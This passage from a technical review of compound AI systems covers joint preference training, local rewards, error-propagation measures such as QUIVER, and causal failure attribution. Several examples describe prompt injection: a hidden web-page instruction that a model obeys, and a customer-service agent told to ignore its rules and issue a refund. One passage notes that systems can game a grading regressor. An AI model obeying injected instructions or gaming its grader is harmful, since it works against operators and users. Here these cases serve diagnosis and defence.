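A random ordering would be correct one time in six, so the untrained system was better than chance but still poor. Joint training more than doubled its success rate. However, the paper's introduction attributes the 32% success rate before training to a system with Stable Diffusion XL, while the training used the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the 32% comes from the newer generator, part of the change is due to the switch in generators.

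The untrained system did almost as well when it sampled four sequences and the regressor picked the best. In the graph, this adds a selector at the end and leaves the other components unchanged. It requires four times as much generation per request and a scorer at run time, but a developer who can meet both requirements could get most of the improvement in ordering without training anything.

Most of the room for improvement seems to have been in the language model. Training it alone, with the diffusion model frozen, added 33 percentage points. Training only the diffusion model added 6, and training both added 41. The gains are close to additive, so the two models seem to have learned mostly separate things. A diffusion model that receives one caption at a time can do little about the order of the images unless the captions make each image's place in the sequence clear.

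The frozen runs measure how much training each component can improve the result, so they don't show that the language model caused most of the failures. In one failed example from before training, the user asked for a lake with increasing ice. The captions correctly described a summer lake without ice, then a thin layer of ice, then a lake frozen solid, but the first two images showed no clear progression. The diffusion model made this error, but it might still have been easier to fix the language model, by having it write captions that the diffusion model could handle.

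The scores also leave some doubt about what the system learned. The paper gives a similar request, for increasing thickness of ice, as an example of success after training. The second of the three new captions specifies no ice yet, so only the last image should contain any. The regressor that labelled the training pairs also graded the results, and a system can learn to raise a regressor's scores in ways that a person would not endorse.

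### Two language models

The other experiment used the Sampling variant. One copy of a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, drafted an answer to a question. A second copy, with its own parameters, received the question and the draft, then wrote the final answer. The training data were an existing set of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. On 193 held-out questions, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained system's answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with the untrained system's answers.

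| System | Win rate against preferred answers | Win rate against the untrained system |
|---|---|---|
| untrained, with prompts only | 12.8% | – |
| only the drafting model trained | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| each model trained separately with DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| only the refining model trained | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| both trained together | 19.8% | 66.4% |

The most important result for compound systems is that joint training scored higher than separate training, 19.8% against 16.6%. On 193 questions, that is a difference of about six answers, too few to establish much. Joint training also did better when the trained systems were compared with the untrained one, by a wider gap of 9 points. On both measures, training only the refining model on system-level preferences also did better than training both models separately, which is some evidence that the kind of feedback matters as well as the amount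 of training.

The advantage of diverse beam search is less certain. With it, the trained system won 68.2% to 68.5% of comparisons with the untrained system, against 66.0% to 67.0% with random sampling. But the standard error on 193 questions is over 3 points, and the main experiment, which also used diverse beam search and two drafts, reached only 66.4%.

Against the preferred answers, training only the drafting model added 3.2 points and training only the refining model added 5.3, but training both added 7.0, less than the 8.5-point sum of the separate gains. One plausible reason is that the refining model receives the question as well as the draft, so it can correct a bad draft by itself. In the image system, the diffusion model does not receive the request directly.

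Wang and colleagues also trained a system of three language models, in which two drafted answers and the third combined them. It beat its untrained version 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The two-model system's performance declined slightly after its peak. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be overoptimisation, a known tendency of DPO to make models worse when it runs for too long.

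The two experiments tested whether images came in the right order and whether GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers highly, in systems of two or three fairly small models. Neither measured harm. A developer could use the same loss with judgements about safety, but those judgements would have to reflect the harm. For example, a judge who sees only a picture of a volcano can't penalise a language model for obeying a hidden instruction in a web page, unless the picture shows the effects.

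### What the theorem requires

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, minimising the Direct loss produces a β-perfectly aligned system (Theorem 1). This means that the odds of a judge preferring one output to another equal the ratio of the system's probabilities for the two outputs, raised to the power β. The reference model must be uniform, giving every output the same probability, and every combination of intermediate and final outputs must have some chance of appearing in the training data. The proof also assumes that the components can reach the lowest possible loss.

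The judge's preference depends only on the final output z, so at the minimum the probability of a run cannot depend on the intermediate output y. The paper does not write out the solution that this implies, but it follows in one step:

p(y, z | x) = exp(r(x, z)/β) / C(x)

where C(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Since y does not appear on the right, every intermediate output must be equally likely whatever the request, and the final output must have the same distribution whatever came before it. In the question-answering system, the ideal drafting model would write random text, and the ideal refining model would ignore it and answer from the question alone. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as the system learning to extract enough information from any intermediate output. But random text contains no information about the question, so all of it has to come through the arrow from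 x to z.

The image system has no arrow from the request x to the diffusion model, so the model's output distribution, p(z | y), can't change with the request once the caption y is fixed. The solution above requires a distribution that changes with the request and not with the caption. The system can meet this requirement only if the judge ranks images the same way for every request, so that the reward in effect ignores x. A system that draws what users ask for needs a reward that depends on x, so no setting of its components reaches the minimum, and the theorem does not apply. A larger diffusion model would not help, because it still would not receive the request.

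A small example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose users ask for either a calm cat or an angry one, and there are two possible captions and two possible images. A good system would repeat the request in the caption and match the image to the caption. But suppose the training pairs cover all combinations of caption and image equally, as the theorem's condition allows. Half the combinations with the right image have the wrong caption, so the diffusion model got the image right only by contradicting the caption. Training therefore rewards the diffusion model equally for following captions and for contradicting them, and rewards the language model equally for correct and incorrect captions. With a uniform reference, the loss is lowest when both models choose at random.

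Data from ordinary runs avoid this problem because most captions in those runs match the request. The image experiment used such data, which may be why training worked there. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO's results typically depend on the data in this way when a model cannot represent the reward. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO favours the first over the second, which is the best of the three. The average reward then falls below its starting value, even with unlimited and accurate preference data.

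A realistic reference model makes the theorem's solution more sensible. The formula then becomes

p(y, z | x) = p_ref(y, z | x) × exp(r(x, z)/β) / C(x)

and the language model should favour captions that tend to lead to good images. The diffusion model can play its part as long as the caption carries everything about the request that affects the judge's preference. It fails when users who want different images end up with the same caption, like the teacher and the historian who both asked about volcanoes. Only the language model can solve this, by writing different captions.

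### A separate reward for each component

SysDPO in effect applies one judgement to the whole system. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) instead train a local reward function for each component, which scores the component's output given its input. The function must rank outputs so that continuing from the higher-ranked one gives, on average, a final result at least as good as continuing from the lower-ranked one.

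To train these functions, Optimas runs the system up to a component, samples two candidate outputs, and runs everything downstream several times from each. The candidate with the better average result becomes the preferred one. This is an intervention in the graph, since only one output is changed and everything that does not depend on it stays fixed. The procedure removes much of the chance variation that the Direct variant of SysDPO leaves in, but it requires extra runs.

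Optimas then improves one component at a time against its local reward. It can rewrite a prompt, adjust a model's parameters, change a setting or choose a different model, so it also works on components whose internal probabilities the developer can't see. It keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set, which had 20 examples in the experiments. Each change can make the other components' local rewards inaccurate, so Optimas retrains these rewards as it goes. A developer who replaces one component after joint training would presumably need to do some retraining too, since the other components have adapted to the old one.

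Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process ends at a system that no change to a single component would improve, though it may not be the best system. Suppose a language model writes German captions for an image generator that works only with German, and the pictures would be better if both used English. Changing only one of them makes the system fail, so an optimiser that changes one component at a time would never switch them to English.

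Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, for tasks such as product recommendation, medical questions and programming, and report an average improvement of 11.92% over the best competing method. But for two of the systems, their results include a baseline that scored higher than the one used to calculate the improvement. The average improvement over the highest baseline for each system is about 10.6%, and Optimas still came first on all five.

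Their test of the local rewards is perhaps more informative. Given two outputs of a component, the trained functions identified the one that led to the better final result 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Apparently even a capable model can't tell good intermediate outputs from bad ones just by reading them, which is a problem for any plan to supervise components separately with a general-purpose judge.

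A local reward also inherits the faults of the system-level one. In a question-answering system, the local reward learned to score short answers higher because the metric for the final answer, word overlap with a reference answer, favoured them. The optimised prompt then limited the component's output length. That is harmless here, but if a system-level score did not account for some kind of harm, the local reward for every component would omit it too.

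### Feedback in words

Another approach passes criticism backwards through the graph as text. In TextGrad, the best-known version, a language model criticises the final output. Further model calls turn this criticism into advice for the components that fed into the output, then for the components before those, and the system uses the advice to rewrite each prompt. Wu and colleagues found that TextGrad made four of their five systems slightly or considerably worse.

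Depth seems to be part of the reason. In *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) lengthened a four-step programming pipeline to as many as 20 steps by adding stages, such as reformatting and style checks, that did not change what the code did. The feedback messages grew from about 2,000 tokens to over 32,000. Summarising the messages kept them short but removed details, so advice to fix a particular undefined variable could become advice to improve code quality. With summaries, the share of components that improved after feedback fell from 36% in the shortest pipeline to 5% in the longest.

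This is the same kind of loss as in a chain of summaries running forwards. SysDPO has no such chain, because every component learns directly from the same comparison. The noise from how well the other components happened to perform may still grow with the size of the system, and Wang and colleagues tested no more than three models.

Chen, Deng and colleagues propose a local alternative. A critic at each component first improves that component's prompt by general standards such as clarity and completeness. The method then makes small edits aimed at the system's overall task, and keeps only those that don't lower the system's validation score. As the pipeline grew from four steps to 20, the share of useful updates fell only from 37% to 33%. The TextGrad test added the same trivial steps, so their triviality can't explain why TextGrad declined much more.

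The edits aimed at the overall task were essential. On a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the full method scored 48.7 on a 100-point measure of answer quality. With only the local critics, it scored 22.3, below the 33.9 of a baseline with no prompt optimisation, even though each component's prompt had improved by its own critic's standards.

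## How errors grow or shrink along the connections

Multiplying the success rates of a chain's stages gives a simple estimate of its reliability. By this estimate, ten stages that are each right 95% of the time give a correct result about 60% of the time. *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper on a ten-stage system for reviewing research literature, makes this calculation but warns that it substantially overstates the problem, because people correct some errors along the way and many errors don't cause others further on. The error budget described earlier is similarly conservative, since it treats every deviation as potentially harmful. A more realistic estimate requires measuring how each connection affects a change that reaches it.

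QUIVER, the framework by Nilayam and Nayak, tracks how changes grow or shrink along a connection by comparing pairs of runs. If the same request leads to different web pages on two runs, QUIVER measures how much the resulting captions differ. A connection amplifies a change if the difference is larger after the connection than before it, and absorbs the change if the difference is smaller.

### Measuring one connection

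The comparison needs a distance for each type of output. QUIVER's distances generally run from 0, for identical outputs, to 1, for entirely different ones:

- For a category, such as the type of request, the distance is 0 if the two outputs match and 1 if they don't.
- For a set, such as the documents a search returns, it is the share of items that appear in only one of the two sets. Two sets of 20 documents with 15 in common contain 25 documents between them. Ten of these appear in only one set, so the distance is 10/25, or 0.4.
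- For a ranked list, it is the number of edits that would turn one list into the other, scaled by length.
- For text, a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
- For a structured record, it is a weighted average of the distances between the fields.

The measured size of a change in a record depends on how its fields are weighted. A planner's output might contain one field that determines which component runs next and another that only explains the decision in a log. An appendix to the QUIVER paper suggests giving routing fields double weight and log-only fields none, but the experiments used equal weights. In a record of five fields, a switch in the routing field then counts for 0.2, the same as a complete change in a log message that no other component reads.

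The edge sensitivity σ of a connection from component i to component j is the average, over pairs of runs, of the downstream distance divided by the upstream one:

σ = average of (d_j / d_i)

The calculation includes only pairs of runs in which d_i exceeds 0.01, because dividing by a number close to zero gives meaningless ratios. σ is above 1 for an amplifier and below 1 for an absorber. The strict definition also requires that the two runs differ only in what component i sends, which is rarely true of logged runs.

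A second measure, occurrence-lift, ignores the size of the change. It is the difference in how often the downstream output changes when the upstream output has changed and when it hasn't:

λ = P(j changes | i changes) − P(j changes | i does not change)

Suppose a developer runs the illustrated-answer system twice on each of ten requests and compares the web page and the first caption. The page changed in six of the ten pairs:

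| Change in the page | Change in the caption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.50 |

The ratios add up to 6.0, so σ = 6.0/6 = 1.0. The caption changed in five of the six pairs where the page differed and in one of the four where it stayed the same, so λ = 5/6 − 1/4 ≈ 0.58.

The connection damped the change in five of the six pairs and amplified it 4.5 times in the sixth. No change passed through at its original size, even though σ is 1.0. Without the sixth pair, σ would be 0.3. The median ratio, 0.375, describes a typical pair better, but it obscures the sixth pair, which a safety analyst would most want to examine.

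### Measurements on three systems

Nilayam and Nayak, of the software company ServiceNow, tested QUIVER on more than 8,200 recorded runs of two production chat systems and a public question-answering chain. System P, whose outputs kept changing at zero temperature, rewrites the request and finds documents. A planner then chooses actions, and a composer writes the reply. System Q starts with a fast and a slow language model working in parallel. Simple requests then take a short route, while the rest go through a company search, a reranker that orders the results by relevance, and a generator that writes the answer. The public chain writes a search query, retrieves passages, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers.

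| System | Connection | σ | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | rewriter to document search | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| P | planner to composer | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| P | document search to composer | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Q | fast model to reranker | 9.02 | not given |
| Q | reranker to generator | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| public chain | first query to second query | 3.23 | 1.18 |
| public chain | second retrieval to answer | 0.28 | 0.15 |

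In each system, the step from the last set of documents to the written answer had a σ of about 0.3. This is plausible, since different documents can often support the same answer.

System P's two amplifiers resemble the invented example. Between 52% and 65% of the pairs had a ratio below 1, 12% to 23% had one above 1.5, and the largest ratio was about 7. The large ratios came mainly from thresholds. Changing one word of a query can push a document into or out of the search results, and a slight change in a planner's input can change the category it chooses. The average ratio is near 1 because a few large amplifications offset many small reductions.

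The two measures can also give conflicting estimates of how strongly one component influences another. In System P, the planner's output changed almost as often when the classification of the user's message stayed the same as when it changed. The connection from the classifier to the planner therefore had a λ of only 0.041. Its σ was 0.857, because σ includes every downstream difference, even those that the downstream component would have produced by itself.

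In the public chain, the second query differed by 0.280 on average even when the first query did not change. The average over all pairs was 0.312, which implies about 0.316 for pairs in which the first query did change. The second query therefore differed only slightly more when the first one changed, even though σ was 3.23. Most of that 3.23 seems to come from dividing the second query's own variation by small changes in the first.

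The average ratio of 9.0 in System Q should also be read with caution. Between runs, the fast model's output changed by 0.180 on average and the reranker's by 0.538, about three times as much. The average ratio is higher because pairs of runs with tiny changes in the fast model's output dominate it. For example, if the fast model's output changes by 0.02 and the ranking by 0.54, that pair contributes a ratio of 27.

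A few common requests may also dominate the average. System Q's 24,693 pairs came from 1,497 runs on 209 distinct requests, and some requests were far more frequent than others. A request that occurs seven times produces 21 pairs, but one that occurs 200 times produces 19,900. With equally frequent requests, there would have been only about 4,600 pairs. The figure of 9.0 is still a good reason to inspect the reranker, but it doesn't reliably show how much a typical change grows on the way there.

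The labels are also fragile when σ is near 1. When Nilayam and Nayak replaced the public chain's retrieval method with an older one, the strong amplifiers and absorbers kept their labels, but three connections with σ near 1 switched between amplifier and absorber.

### Multiplying along a path

QUIVER estimates how much a change grows or shrinks over several connections by multiplying their sensitivities. If one connection doubles a change and the next halves it, the change should come out at its original size. This assumes that each connection scales large and small changes by the same factor, and that the sensitivities of successive connections are unrelated.

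The second assumption is doubtful when a few large ratios determine the average. Suppose each of two connections halves a change on three quarters of runs and multiplies it by 2.5 on the rest. Each has a σ of 1, so the rule gives 1 for the path. The true average is 1.75 if both connections amplify on the same runs, and 0.75 if they never amplify on the same run.

Nilayam and Nayak report that the products in System P came within 4% of the sensitivities they measured over whole paths. One of their two checks concerns the message classifier, which reaches the composer only through the planner. The product is 0.857 × 1.069 = 0.916, and the measured value is 0.879. The other check concerns the rewriter, which has three routes to the composer:

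| Route from rewriter to composer | Product of sensitivities |
|---|---|
| through document search and planner | 1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 = 0.356 |
| through document search only | 1.128 × 0.313 = 0.353 |
| through planner only | 0.297 × 1.069 = 0.317 |

The measured total is 0.366, close to the first product. If each route carried a separate share of the change and the shares added up, the total would be 1.03, almost three times the measured value. The paper's formula for independent parallel changes, the square root of the sum of the squares, would give 0.59.

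The three products probably count much of the same change, because a change in the rewriter's output also changes the documents, and both feed the planner. The measured ratio between rewriter and planner already includes whatever reached the planner through the documents. The close match with one route does not show that the rule works where branches rejoin. The 4% check covers connections in sequence and not parallel branches, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix.

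Another appendix, on estimation, describes a better method for a component with several parents. It fits a regression:

d_j = sum of α_i d_i over the parents + sum of γ_ik d_i d_k over pairs of parents + noise

The coefficient α_i estimates the effect of parent i when changes in the other parents are held constant, and γ_ik shows whether changes in parents i and k reinforce or offset each other. Five parents need 15 coefficients, one for each parent and one for each of the ten pairs, so the method requires hundreds of pairs of runs. The paper's tables contain average ratios rather than these coefficients, so the separate contributions of the rewriter's three routes remain unknown. Even the regression uses only distances, which have no direction, although changes in opposite directions might cancel out in the reply. For example, the planner might drop a topic while the search finds more documents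 about it.

The product rule is less accurate in the other systems. In System Q, the path from the fast model through the company search to the reranker has a product of 3.635 × 4.092 = 14.9, but the measured value is 9.0. For the slow model, the product is 14.0 and the measured value is 6.0. In the public chain, the product over the four steps from the first query to the answer is 0.33, but the measured value is 1.19. The results also list shortcuts, such as a connection from the first query directly to the second. With these included, the products for the routes range from 0.33 to 2.25.

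These gaps matter because Nilayam and Nayak propose using the products to decide what to retest. After a developer changes one component, only downstream components whose path sensitivity exceeds some limit would need new tests. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the graph is strictly sequential. A developer who changed how the public chain writes its first query would not retest the answers, even though the measured sensitivity from that query to the answer is 1.19. Measuring the whole path directly is safer and uses the same logs.

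A guarantee requires worst cases instead of averages. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives one for a chain in which stage k adds an error of at most ε_k and enlarges any difference it receives by at most a factor L_k:

final error ≤ the sum, over all stages, of ε_k × the product of L for every later stage

If each of three successive stages adds an error of at most 0.01 and at most doubles the error it receives, the final error is at most 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) proves a similar result for distributions of outputs, in which errors only add up if no stage can enlarge a difference. A measured σ can't replace L, because L has to cover the worst possible pair of inputs. A component with a threshold may have no finite L, since an arbitrarily small change in its input can flip the output to another category.

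In systems that keep receiving new data, an error's effect can also fade with time. Pan and colleagues assume that an error in one part of a self-driving car's software immediately raises the error rate of the next part, and that this effect then decays exponentially as new sensor data replace the old.

### When a small change switches the route

Some changes affect which components run as well as what they produce. QUIVER records a change of route when two runs differ in a decision, such as whether to search the web. A component's bifurcation threshold β is the smallest change in its output that accompanies a change of route.

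In System P, 12.9% of ordinary pairs took different routes for the same request. When Nilayam and Nayak replaced the rewriter's prompt with variants, the figure rose to 37.5%. They conclude that the upstream change caused the additional switches, and it probably caused many of them. But the 12.9% comes from 500 requests, while the 37.5% comes from 115 that they chose because the system had been close to taking another route. Those requests would presumably switch more often than average even with the original prompt, so running them repeatedly with that prompt would give a fairer baseline. The new prompts also changed the rewritten requests a great deal, by 0.70 to 0.75 on average.

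Other interventions show that the overall rate of route changes is not enough for a diagnosis. Flipping the classification of the user's message changed the route in 36.5% of pairs, almost the same rate as changing the rewriter's prompt. But the flip changed the planner's output by about 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for the prompt change, so the disturbance travelled differently. Setting the web-search hint to "certain" changed the route in 75.9% of pairs, but this setting exists to switch the web search on, so the high rate is not a sign of fragility.

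The thresholds are harder to interpret. The estimate for the rewriter is about 0.25, but few tests involved changes smaller than 0.4, and the paper calls the figure an upper limit. The definition is also a problem, because in ordinary runs System P sometimes changed route when the rewriter's output was identical, which makes the rewriter's threshold zero. If a route can change by chance, the smallest upstream change seen alongside a switch will tend to fall with more runs. The planner's threshold in ordinary runs was 0.102, yet routes changed in the experiment with the rewriter's prompts when the planner change was only about 0.01. A curve showing how often the route switches for each size of upstream change would be more useful than a single threshold.

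### Shared causes and unrealistic test inputs

Logs can appear to show a connection that does not exist. In System P, several components read the user's request directly, and Nilayam and Nayak warn that such a shared input can bias their estimates. Both runs in a pair start from the same request, so the request can't explain a difference between them, but some requests leave more room for variation than others.

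Suppose two components have no effect on each other, and half of all requests are ambiguous. Each component changes its output in 80% of pairs on ambiguous requests and in 10% on clear ones. When the first has changed, the request is probably ambiguous, so the second has also changed in 72% of cases. When the first has not changed, the second has changed in only 23%. The occurrence-lift is therefore about 0.49, solely because both components change more often on ambiguous requests.

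Intervening on the first component's output avoids this problem. Nilayam and Nayak say they used interventions to check the estimates from logs, but their published results do not include sensitivities from the interventions to compare with those from ordinary runs.

Sensitivities also depend on the inputs a component normally receives, and tests often supply better ones. *PCFBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models design devices that control light, ran a pipeline based on GPT-4o-mini in two ways. The end-to-end score was 0.380 when the pipeline was given correct information from the earlier stages, but 0.215 when it had to use its own earlier outputs. Testing each stage only on correct inputs would have missed this loss.

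QUIVER checks for such gaps by comparing each component's actual outputs with the expected ones in the test data. In System P, the average distance between them ranged from 0.047 for the message classifier to 0.900 for the document search. In one case, large gaps appeared mainly in the fields that list documents, because someone had raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 20 without updating the expected answers. Here the fault was in the tests, but a component that performs badly would also produce a large gap, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

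### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, study how uncertainty accumulates when a language model takes several steps in sequence. They split the uncertainty about step t, measured as entropy H, into two parts:

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | earlier steps, x) + I(y_t; earlier steps | x)

The first part is intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once the earlier steps are known. The second is inherited uncertainty, which equals the mutual information between this step and the earlier ones. Suppose a search returns one of two pages with equal probability, and a language model always writes one caption for one page and a different caption for the other. The caption has one bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited. If the model instead ignores the page and chooses between the two captions at random, the caption still has one bit of uncertainty, but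 all of it is intrinsic. σ would be above zero in both cases, while λ would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

On tasks that involved operating a Linux computer or searching Wikipedia, Duan and colleagues found that intrinsic uncertainty dominated the first few steps and inherited uncertainty dominated most of the later ones. This pattern is partly built into their method. They can't calculate the inherited part exactly, so they estimate it from how much the sampled decisions varied at each earlier step. The final formula doesn't include the later decision, so a connection that absorbed every change would still appear to pass uncertainty on. The estimate also adds a term for each earlier step, so it tends to grow as the run goes on.

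UProp has some practical value. One test of an uncertainty measure is how often it scores a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. On the Linux tasks, UProp averaged 77.1% across five models, against 74.8% for the best method that treats each step separately. Removing the inherited part lowered the result by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and removing the intrinsic part lowered it by 3.2. By default, UProp samples ten whole runs and ten decisions at every step, which may be too slow for a system in use.

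### Errors in chains and teams of agents

QUIVER and UProp measure variation, which doesn't necessarily involve mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tried to track factual errors directly. They had two or three language models answer the same prompt in turn, and gave each later model all the earlier answers as well. An automated method compared the claims in each answer with reference facts, used a language model to judge them, and scored the answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

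The errors shrank along the chains. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, a ratio of 0.645. In chains of two, the ratio was 0.837.

However, part of the improvement came from the choice of models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for the third, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA always last. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reviewing earlier answers from the effect of using a different model.

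A further test varied the order of the models. Chains ending with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while chains ending with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it answered first, so seeing two earlier answers seems to have reduced its score by about a fifth. This improvement is smaller than the 36% reduction in the main experiment.

The fall in the score came with a fall in factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately. Accuracy declined from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three. They also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next and found that later models corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and made 7.3% worse. In another 15.2% of cases, the later model deleted the claim or tried to correct something that was already right.

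*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger amplification figure. The study compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several agents, in 260 combinations of model, layout and task. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing and programming. In the independent layout, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised layout, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work. In the decentralised layout, the agents debate. The hybrid layout is centralised but also lets agents message each other directly.

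The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. The overall success rates show that these figures can't be a comparison of error rates, though they look like one. The third column below divides each layout's failure rate by the single agent's.

| Layout | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Published amplification factor |
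|---|---|---|---|
| single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a system that failed on every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high. Kim and colleagues explain that the published factor is a "trace-level" measure, which estimates from the agents' text how much extra work coordination failures caused. They put the ratio of task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their explanation is hard to apply to independent agents, which exchange no messages and for which the paper records no coordination failures.

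Other papers have repeated the 17.2 figure without making this distinction. Nilayam and Nayak cite it as context for their sensitivities, which measure something else. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites it next to a proof that n independent agents can raise the failure rate by at most a factor of n, which would be 3 in this experiment.

The published factor's direct effect on success was also not significant (p = 0.658) in a statistical model that included other features of the layouts. Each layout has a single value of the factor for all tasks, so the data could hardly separate the factor's effect from the effects of other differences between the layouts.

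The layout still makes a difference, but whether several agents do better than one depends on the task. On financial analysis, the centralised layout succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. On planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the centralised layout succeeded 28.2% of the time, independent agents 17.0% and a single agent 56.8%. Central checking reduced some kinds of error. Agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% when they worked independently. In the hybrid layout, though, numerical errors were more common than with a single agent.

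In some of these layouts, agents pass messages back and forth. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) shows that errors in such loops can keep growing if they spread faster than the agents correct them.

### Whether a change is harmful

A sensitivity does not indicate whether a change is for better or worse. If the second of two runs corrects a mistake in the first, the correction still counts as a change. Designers sometimes want high sensitivity. A checker that approves everything has a sensitivity of zero, but the checker in the illustrated-answer system should reverse its verdict when a small change in an image turns a harmless scene into a gruesome one.

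Comparing repeated runs also misses errors that are the same in every run. If the search tool always returns the same false page, the error doesn't appear in σ or λ. Outputs that are a small distance apart can also differ in dangerous ways. For example, a caption that calls a mushroom safe to eat may be textually similar to one that calls it unsafe, but the difference could kill someone.

An analyst can still use sensitivities, as System Q's reranker shows. Its output varied more between runs than any other component's, but little of that variation reached the generator's output. Nilayam and Nayak suspected that the reranker added instability but not much value. The developers tried the system without it, found that quality did not fall, and removed it. The paper reports that the answers then improved, though it gives no figures. The trial was essential because a useful reranker could have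 produced the same sensitivities. The generator might have written consistent answers because the reranker always put the best documents somewhere near the top.

Measuring how much harm errors cause downstream requires someone to judge which outputs are wrong. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, includes such a test of the pipeline used to build it. In one part of that pipeline, the final stage had an error rate of 31.4% when the earlier stages had made no mistakes and 47.5% when they had. The difference is large, but the earlier stages were usually right, so only 15.7% of the final errors occurred in cases with a mistake upstream. Even if those mistakes caused the whole difference, eliminating them would remove only about 5% of the final errors.

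## Finding the component that caused a failure

When a compound system causes harm, its developers have to decide which component to repair. To do this, they need to find out what went wrong in that particular run, a task known as failure attribution. Edge sensitivities and training runs with frozen components are not enough, because they describe how a system behaves on average. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails, but as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, a system built on language models can fail silently, and the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later.

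The cause of a harmful action can lie in an earlier step than the one that performed it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but that step only carried out the agent's earlier decision, so a developer who inspected the refund tool would find nothing wrong with it.

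Blaming the first component with a visible fault is also unreliable. The error that caused the failure may be in an earlier output that broke none of the rules the developer thought to check. An early fault can also be less important than a later one. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the missing character in a short computer program. The first visible fault was at step 8, when one agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, which another agent passed on at step 9. The decisive error was at step 12, when a third agent made up a solution instead of looking for the missing definitions.

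### What it means to intervene

A structural causal model is a directed acyclic graph with a rule for what happens when someone changes a node from outside. Each node's value is a function of its parents' values and independent random noise. Image z1, for example, is a function of caption y1 and the diffusion model's starting noise. The operation do(y1 = c) replaces the function that produces the caption with the fixed text c and leaves every other function unchanged. In the factorisation, this deletes the factor p(y1 | x, w) and replaces y1 with c in the remaining factors.

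Setting a value in this way is different from observing it. Suppose one request in ten brings back a web page with a hidden instruction to mention a brand, and the language model always obeys. Then

P(y2 mentions the brand | y1 mentions it) = 1

P(y2 mentions the brand | do(y1 mentions it)) = 0.1

Both captions get the brand from the web page, and in the logs either both mention it or neither does. If an analyst writes the brand into y1 by hand, the page stays the same and so does the chance that y2 mentions the brand, so correcting y1 would not fix y2.

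Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who claims something earlier in a run caused a failure should support the claim with an intervention.

### Redrawing one step

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay (CAR), treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. At each step the language model receives the full history so far and chooses an action, and a tool returns a result. CAR can redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from some step onwards. To find the cause of a failure, it uses the first of these:

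1. Keep all the actions before step k as they were in the failed run.
2. Draw a new action at step k from the same model, given the same history.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, choosing a new action at every later step.
4. Repeat this many times, and calculate how often the run ends badly, with a confidence interval.
5. Do the same for every step, and compare each result with the original outcome.
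6. Choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

We need the last rule because redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the refund agent gives in to the malicious message 30% of the time and always acts on its decision.

| Step redrawn | Later steps redrawn with it | Reruns that end in a refund | Change from the failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
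| look up the order | decision, refund, confirmation | 30% | −70 points |
| decide to refund | refund, confirmation | 30% | −70 points |
| issue the refund | confirmation | 100% | 0 |
| write the confirmation | none | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order did not contribute to the failure, but redrawing that step gives the agent another chance to make the right decision. Redrawing the lookup therefore has as large an effect as redrawing the decision itself. The decision is the last step with an effect, which Shah calls the point of commitment.

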